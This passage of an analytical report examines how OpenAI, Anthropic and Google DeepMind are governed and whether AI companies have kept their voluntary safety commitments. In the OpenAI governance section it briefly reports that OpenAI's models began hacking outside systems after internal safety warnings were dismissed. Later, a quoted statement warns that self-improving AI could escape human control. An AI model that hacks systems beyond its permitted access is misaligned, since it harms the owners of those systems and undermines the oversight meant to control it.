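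Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had more room to refuse. The law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its founding document, but it doesn't set how much weight each should get. A decision is lawful if the directors were properly informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't choose something that nobody of sound judgement would approve. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict. A board could meet this standard whether it held back a risky model for a year or released it at once.

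Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, which was about $19 billion worth at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. Anthropic's listing therefore made many more people eligible to sue, but all of them are investors, who are more likely to complain about too little profit than too much. Somebody harmed by an AI model might sue on other grounds, such as negligence, but not because the directors struck the wrong balance.

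The company must also report to its stockholders every two years on how it has pursued its public benefit, but it doesn't have to publish the report or get an outside audit. Courts have rarely, if ever, ruled on what the balancing duty means. In practice, the legal form lets directors put safety ahead of profit but puts almost no pressure on them to do so.

### How OpenAI changed

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so nobody could own shares in it or take its profits. Musk, one of the founders, gave $38 million in the early years.

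In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter with an unusual promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise directly addressed the problem of racing, since two companies that combine their efforts have no reason to cut safety work to beat each other.

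Donations couldn't pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investment. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had no obligation to investors when their interests conflicted with the mission. The cap was high from the start, and *The Economist* reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years.

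#### The board uses its power

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do so, and investors had no vote. But nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, according to Fortune (2026). Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

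Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. People still dispute the cause of the quarrel (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Fortune cites reports that safety was part of it, while an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but no means of running the company without its staff. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's poor explanation probably mattered too, so the episode doesn't prove that the share sale decided the outcome.

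#### The 2025 bargain

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged this in court, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

The deal closed in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, and Microsoft about 27%. Investors and staff got ordinary shares, with no limit on what they could earn. In return, the attorneys general secured several conditions. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, and a safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release. The committee's chair may not sit on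 the company's board.

| | Who controlled OpenAI | Limit on profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | No private profit at all |
| 2018 Charter | No change | No change, but a promise to stand aside for a safe rival |
| 2019 capped-profit company | The nonprofit's board, now with investors to satisfy | 100 times the investment for the first investors |
| 2023 dismissal of Altman | The same board in law, but staff and Microsoft could resist it | No change |
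| 2025 recapitalisation | The Foundation, through its right to appoint directors | None |

OpenAI gave up its limit on profit but kept more of the nonprofit's control than it had planned. The rule on safety decisions is stronger than anything in ordinary Delaware law, because it excludes profit from those decisions instead of weighing it against other interests. The attorneys general can also enforce the rule, even though they own no shares. The weak point is that most of the Foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. In September 2026, as Basu recounts, *The New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that can stop a release is of little use unless it receives such warnings and acts on them.

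#### Musk's lawsuit and the Charter

Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from the nonprofit. He asked the court to award up to $150 billion to the Foundation, remove Altman and dismantle the for-profit company (Ruwitch, 2026). On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury considered only whether he had sued in time, so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026).

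The Charter's promise to assist a rival is a statement of policy and has never had much legal force. OpenAI alone judges whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to success, and the conditions of 2025 include no test for when OpenAI should stand aside. The promise has become relevant because Anthropic is now at least level with OpenAI on most measures and presents itself as the more cautious of the two, but OpenAI has announced no plan to stop competing with it. On the four tests, the promise is vague about when it applies, and OpenAI would face no penalty for breaking it.

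### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was founded in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Willison (2026) found in the company's filings that its stated purpose was first to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" and later to develop it for humanity's long-term benefit. Neither wording would help a judge decide whether a particular model should go on sale.

Since the legal form leaves so much to directors, Anthropic focused on who chooses them. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a class of share, Class T, that earns no money but gives the trust the right to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

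The trust has been slow to use this right. Under the original plan, its appointees would have been a majority of the board by November 2024, but they did not become a majority until April 2026. One of them resigned the next month, and the seat was still empty in early October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei, the chief executive, breaking any tie.

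One trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests he did anything improper, but trustees would be more independent if they couldn't later take jobs at the company. The four trustees in place in October included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety.

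*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees don't approve models or set strategy. Anthropic must warn them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to others. To stop a release that the managers favoured, the trustees would have to persuade their directors or replace them, and the new majority would then have to give the order. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release more directly, at least on paper.

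#### Who can overrule it

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it didn't publish the threshold. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could act against stockholders' wishes. Three years later, loops found no provision for this stockholder override in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

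The 2026 share offering moved most of the shareholders' power to insiders. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders run, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Employees hold Class E shares, which vote only on a few protected matters. Mowshowitz reads the documents as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Outside investors can't do so alone, so a hostile fund could not overrule the trustees by buying shares.

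The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a takeover (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). So the trust should matter more later than it does now, if the founders and staff don't change it before then.

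#### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, above its suggested range of $70 to $78. It raised about $78.8 billion, plus $26 billion from a concurrent private sale (Vonk 2026, *Anthropic goes public*).

Anthropic warned buyers in a prospectus with more than 90 pages of risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI (Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). It also told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. It gave examples of business it had already turned down, such as image and video generation, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). The company said it wanted the computing power for research and safety, but a company short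 of computing power might have made the same choice for commercial reasons.

An investor who bought shares after reading these warnings will find it hard to claim later that Anthropic hid its willingness to forgo profit. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much profit it would give up for safety. The strong demand for the shares fits his reading, since investors who expected large sacrifices would probably have paid less. But they may simply have expected Anthropic to grow quickly enough to afford those sacrifices.

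### OpenAI stays private for now

In September 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz). Later that month he said the offering would wait until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions". Around the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

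The safety reason has some basis. A listed company has to explain every bad quarter to the public, and Altman had told staff in June that progress on self-improving AI might make it better to be private for a while (The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*). But there were commercial reasons too. The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reports that advisers urged a delay because markets were volatile and SpaceX's shares had done badly after its own offering. It also reports that the main obstacle was Altman's wish for a $1 trillion valuation.

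Private investors also expect a return, so raising $30 billion from them creates much the same pressure to grow. Staying private means OpenAI doesn't have to publish its accounts and risks. The delay would be better evidence of caution if OpenAI had slowed its spending or turned money away.

### Google DeepMind asks for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to add safeguards after selling the London laboratory to Google in 2014. At the time of the sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, but it has never named the members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. One proposal was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, on the grounds that no single company should control very powerful AI.

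Google ended the talks in 2021, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported that May. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because Google owned all of it, covered its losses and supplied its computing power. Two years later Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, now builds the models in Google's products. Its leaders can still argue for caution, but they have no shareholder vote or trust to support them if Google disagrees. OpenAI and Anthropic got their safeguards because they wrote them before investors had the power to refuse.

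### Pledging the profits in advance

A company could promise to give away part of its profits without changing who controls it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding commitment to donate a share of their profits if those profits ever become extremely large compared with the world economy. Signing costs little at the start, because such profits are unlikely, and it may win the company goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law would allow the commitment, since courts give directors wide freedom over corporate donations.

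Suppose a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on the next band. If world output is $120 trillion, payments begin when annual profits pass $120 billion. A company that made $2 trillion would owe about $11 billion at the 1% rate and $160 billion at the 20% rate, or roughly 9% of its profits. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing yet, since even their revenue is well below $120 billion a year.

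The clause is mainly a plan for sharing wealth, but it would also make winning less valuable. In the earlier example of two countries racing, hurrying added 2 to a country's expected prize. If the winner had to give away a fifth of its prize, hurrying would add only 1.5. This would slightly weaken the incentive to hurry, but only when the prize is big enough to trigger the clause, so it wouldn't affect a company competing for ordinary revenue.

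No frontier AI company has publicly signed such a clause. OpenAI's profit cap came closest, but OpenAI dropped it in 2025, before making any profit for the cap to limit. Promising the cap had required little sacrifice, and it was easy to drop because the people it restrained agreed to do so. Anthropic's version may last longer. It has put about 5% of its shares, worth some $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund for public benefit, and shares already handed over are harder to take back than a promise about future profits.

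### Companies that belong to foundations

Some Danish companies have had a similar structure for a century. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a charity, controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 28% of its shares and 77% of its votes. Foundations also control Carlsberg and many smaller Danish firms.

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that listed Danish companies controlled by foundations performed no worse than others, although economists might expect them to do badly because nobody at the top gets rich from success. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and his colleagues found that such companies borrow less, change their managers less often and survive longer. Founders who give their company to a charity may have built unusual companies in the first place, so the foundations may not explain all of these results. Still,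 the research is good evidence that a company can compete for decades without owners who want to maximise their own wealth.

Novo Nordisk is much weaker evidence that a foundation will hold a company back. Like its rivals, it raised US insulin prices for years, and it announced large cuts only in 2023, under heavy political pressure. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation that controls it forced out most of the independent directors because it wanted faster change. The foundation used its power to make the company more competitive. This is reasonable for a charity that depends on dividends, and the OpenAI Foundation has the same reason to do it, since its wealth is mostly OpenAI stock.

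Thomsen's work with Henry Hansmann also suggests that foundation-owned companies do better when the foundation's board is more separate from the company's. OpenAI's two boards overlap heavily. Anthropic's trust is more separate, and it has no dividends to protect because it owns nothing of value.

#### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the contract created an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The board's members chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't easily remove them. The arrangement mostly worked for two decades.

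In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. Seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in protest, according to Fortune. The next year Ben & Jerry's parent, Unilever, sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept the ice cream on sale. After Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025, the new parent imposed term limits that pushed out the chair of Ben & Jerry's board.

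The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the original contract was "an ill-considered arrangement" because it let people with no stake do unlimited damage to the owner. Supporters of the board believe the owner broke its word as soon as the mission became expensive. Both accounts help explain what happened. An independent board with no stake could make decisions the owner hated, but the owner controlled the money and the contracts and found ways around the board.

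### Does the money win anyway?

Many critics conclude that no legal structure can withstand pressure from people who expect to get rich. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. All have pledged to give away 80%, which would still leave each with about $4 billion, and a founder with charitable plans may want a higher share price to fund them. Employees also hold stock, and they can help overrule the trust.

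Defenders reply that a company's legal structure can separate voting power from financial stakes. Anthropic's outside shareholders, for example, can't vote out directors for delaying a model. Staff don't always push towards profit either. Many joined because of the mission. OpenAI's staff saved Altman's job by threatening to walk out, and staff could use the same threat against a reckless chief executive. A founder who already has billions may also care more about avoiding a disaster than about making more money.

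The reply is strong on outside investors, because Anthropic has protected itself from them better than almost any other listed company. It is much weaker on insiders, because the structure relies on founders and employees to restrain a company that is making them rich. Their judgement may well be good, but outsiders can neither check nor correct it.

Under a stronger design, people with no stake in the company could stop a release, would learn about problems early, and could rely on a public authority to enforce their decisions. OpenAI has the public enforcement but not the separate boards, while Anthropic has disinterested trustees but lets insiders overrule them. Even this design would bind only one company. If its trustees held back a model while rivals released theirs, they might only make their own company poorer. They could be confident of making the world safer only if the rivals had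 promised to wait as well.

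## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have jointly made several promises, so their records can be compared. They have mostly done what was easy or useful to them anyway, and they have rewritten several promises that looked likely to become burdensome.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy to run it. They also promised to label AI-made audio and images, report what their models can and can't do, study harms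 to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scores all 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 76% of the time, and settled their disagreements with colleagues. A company earned a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, so news reports, leaks and outside research didn't count.

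Wang and colleagues found an average score of 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero in that area, and none scored above two thirds.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company can score zero on weight security because it doesn't disclose its good protections, or get full marks for a good policy that it publishes but ignores. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Labelling AI-made content had the highest average (92%), partly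 because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. Some commitments also made little sense for companies that mostly use other companies' models and so have few weights of their own to protect.

The average therefore means that an outsider reading the companies' publications could confirm only about half their promises, not that the companies broke the other half. That is a poor result on the second of the four tests, whether outsiders can check, and it leaves the companies' conduct largely unknown. Secrecy about how companies protect their model weights is partly justified, because the details could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

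The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates made a more demanding promise, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each would publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The law firm Freshfields explains that the framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. The companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish the details before a summit in France in early 2025. Other companies signed later.

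Twelve companies have published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that hadn't: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Mistral, the leading French AI company, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. Neither seems to have faced any penalty for missing the deadline.

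#### How good are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

The standard was deliberately high, and AI companies haven't had decades to develop their methods, as airlines have. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't come only from a lack of known methods. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

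The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The highest grade for safety frameworks alone was a B−. Anthropic and OpenAI were at the top in both assessments, which used different methods, but scores were generally low.

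Both mostly judge documents, which a company may not follow in practice. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual safety report, although the company had promised to share test results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded the limits on hacking ability that xAI had set in its draft framework. xAI published the final version the next month without those limits.

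#### Which way the frameworks are moving

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The frameworks also grew longer, and the companies added 173 new commitments. If these additions are counted as changes, that share falls to slightly less than half.

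Companies were also less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. In their own explanations, they failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. That difference disappears if a vague mention of the subject counts as disclosure. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, and nobody except Zhu checked it independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall direction.

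### Promises that companies weakened or dropped

The table sets out four of the most important changes.

| Promise | Old wording | New wording | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause (2023, dropped February 2026) | Not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Delay such models if it has a significant lead | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers setting the pace |
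| Google's weapons pledge (2018, dropped February 2025) | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |
| OpenAI's computing power for alignment (July 2023) | 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years | No replacement figure | It would spread the work across its research teams |
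| OpenAI's safeguards (changed April 2025) | No exception for what rivals do | It may relax them if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | A rival's release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve |

#### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It first loosened this promise in October 2024, saying that if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's list of revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

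Anthropic put its stricter safeguards in place in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make biological weapons. It deserves credit for acting before it was certain of the danger. But about a week before the release, it had narrowed the standard for protecting the model's weights, so that its security no longer had to stop some sophisticated insiders from stealing them.

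In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, so they made a weak case for getting others to act. Governments had shown less interest in safety than expected. And one company might be unable to build some safeguards for future models, such as protection against the most capable state hackers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

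Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. Because OpenAI is such a close competitor, that promise currently requires very little of Anthropic. The company also promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

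Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its promise, but it also means the old promise was weaker than it sounded. *TIME*, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, noted that Anthropic's leaders had for years cited the promise as evidence that they could withstand market pressure.

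*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't follow, but warns that rivals may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points seem right. Anthropic says it had met the stricter safeguards at "reasonable costs", and it withdrew the promise before reaching the level at which it expected much higher costs. It therefore kept the promise while the costs were reasonable, and nobody will find out whether it would have kept it at much higher cost.

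#### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its pledge after thousands of employees objected to its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The pledge probably had some effect for a time. Google let the project's contract lapse, and in October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

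By 2025 Google's rivals were seeking military work, and Hassabis and a colleague announced Google's new principles in a post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". That may be a sincere view about national security, but the new principles also removed an obstacle to a growing line of business, and they don't rule out any particular weapon.

#### OpenAI's computing power for alignment

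In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than humans, which means making them reliably do what people intend. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

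OpenAI's promise was less specific than it looked, because the company never explained how it would measure the 20% or how quickly it would provide it. Outsiders could learn what had happened only from people willing to talk. If *Fortune*'s account is right, OpenAI failed to keep the promise even though it became easier to keep every year. The 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and the company has bought far more since.

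#### Clauses about what rivals do

OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival's dangerous system only if it confirms the danger, announces the change, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows it to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, but that it would then acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act.

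The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also makes some sense to refuse a large sacrifice that prevents almost no harm. But the least careful company can set the standard for everyone. Suppose two companies have safeguards worth 8 out of 10 and a third releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards worth 3. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the first two could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

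### Promises kept at a cost

Companies have sometimes held models back. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but didn't release it, partly for fear of starting a race. Anthropic hadn't promised to wait. OpenAI then took a large lead with consumers. The delay may be the most expensive act of restraint by any AI company, though nobody knows how well a chatbot from a small, unknown company would have sold.

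Other safety decisions have cost companies less. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI delayed a model by several weeks for more safety tests, but it lost little revenue because the model was to be free to download. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. The restriction kept a valuable product from most customers, but it also advertised how capable the company's models had become.

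Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies with links to the Chinese Communist Party. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, and an executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $250 million would have been about 5% of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $5 billion a year. The claim is plausible, but both estimates come from the company. The ban also made it harder for Chinese competitors to train their own models on Claude's answers, so it protected Anthropic's business as well as its mission. The ban shows that Anthropic will turn away some customers, which is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding its best model from all of them.

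#### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic faced a harder test over its limits on military use, which it refused to lift. In July 2025 the Defense Department (now the Department of War) agreed to contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The department later demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if the company kept its limits.

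After the department carried out that threat, Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the label could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026, far more than the contract was worth. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, no other AI company, not even a Chinese one, has faced equivalent sanctions.

Anthropic's rivals didn't join its refusal. xAI accepted the department's terms, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. Altman said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes, so critics objected that its limits added little to existing law. OpenAI then added more explicit wording on surveillance, and Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".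 Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, but their employers kept doing business with the department.

The refusal also brought Anthropic some benefit. Its app reached first place on Apple's American download chart that weekend, and a race to the top needs rewards like this. Nobody could have counted on that in advance, so it doesn't make the refusal less impressive.

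Still, the limits that Anthropic defended were narrow. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers also criticised Anthropic's other military work, including work reportedly linked to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians.

Three days before Trump's order, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. That promise concerned catastrophic risks and had little to do with the department's demands, so the threats probably didn't cause the change, although the timing led to suspicion that they had. Competition better explains why Anthropic kept one promise and dropped the other. Refusing a customer, even a powerful one, left it free to keep improving its models and selling them to everybody else, while a pause would have let its rivals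 overtake it.

### How the promises do on the four tests

| Promise | Specific? | Can outsiders check? | What does breaking it cost? | Kept when expensive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Mostly not | About half, from what companies publish | Bad publicity | Largely unknown |
| Seoul commitments | The deadline was, but most thresholds aren't | They can see the framework, but not whether the company follows it | Bad publicity, and now possible fines in California | Several companies loosened their frameworks first |
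| Anthropic's pause | Partly, but its thresholds proved ambiguous | Partly, as Anthropic judged its own tests | Criticism | Withdrawn before the most expensive stage |
| Google's weapons pledge | Fairly | Partly, when contracts become public | Protests by staff | For a time |
| OpenAI's computing power | It had a number, but no clear way to measure it | No | Loss of researchers | No, by *Fortune*'s account |
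| Anthropic's military limits | Yes | Hardly | Loss of reputation | Yes |

Breaking a promise has cost companies very little. Anthropic's revenue and value rose steeply in the nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. A California law now lets the state fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. A company can also avoid the fine by rewriting its framework first, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

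Specific wording helped less than one might expect. OpenAI's promise of computing power for the team included a number, but it failed because outsiders couldn't see how much the team received. Anthropic's promise on military use survived the greatest pressure. It was both specific and unusually public, because the department's demand made the choice visible. Customers, staff and rivals would have noticed if Anthropic had given in.

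### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of well-known academics and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

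The signatories disagree about much else. They include Nate Soares, who wants AI development stopped, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go faster. The Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl also signed. A few signatories, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, work for other AI companies and might gain if Anthropic lost its reputation for safety.

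AI companies have weakened their safety pledges, but it is only partly fair to say they did so quietly. Anthropic announced the end of its pause promise and explained it at length. It also publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, which no other company in Zhu's study does. However, it published none for its largest revision, in February 2026, and its explanation didn't clearly identify 58 of the 86 significant changes. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

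Whether Anthropic is "a safe AI company" depends on the standard. It got the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also signed the statement, which is consistent with that grade because a company can be more careful than its rivals without being careful enough.

Anthropic answers the main charge in its scaling policy. It argues that if it stopped alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This may be true, but any company that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will stop. The argument justifies racing only while the others race too. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies said they wanted to slow down together, and whether they do will show how much they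 meant it.

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, went further than the statement and urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Many of them think they can do more good by staying. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the example of Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. He has stayed even though he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

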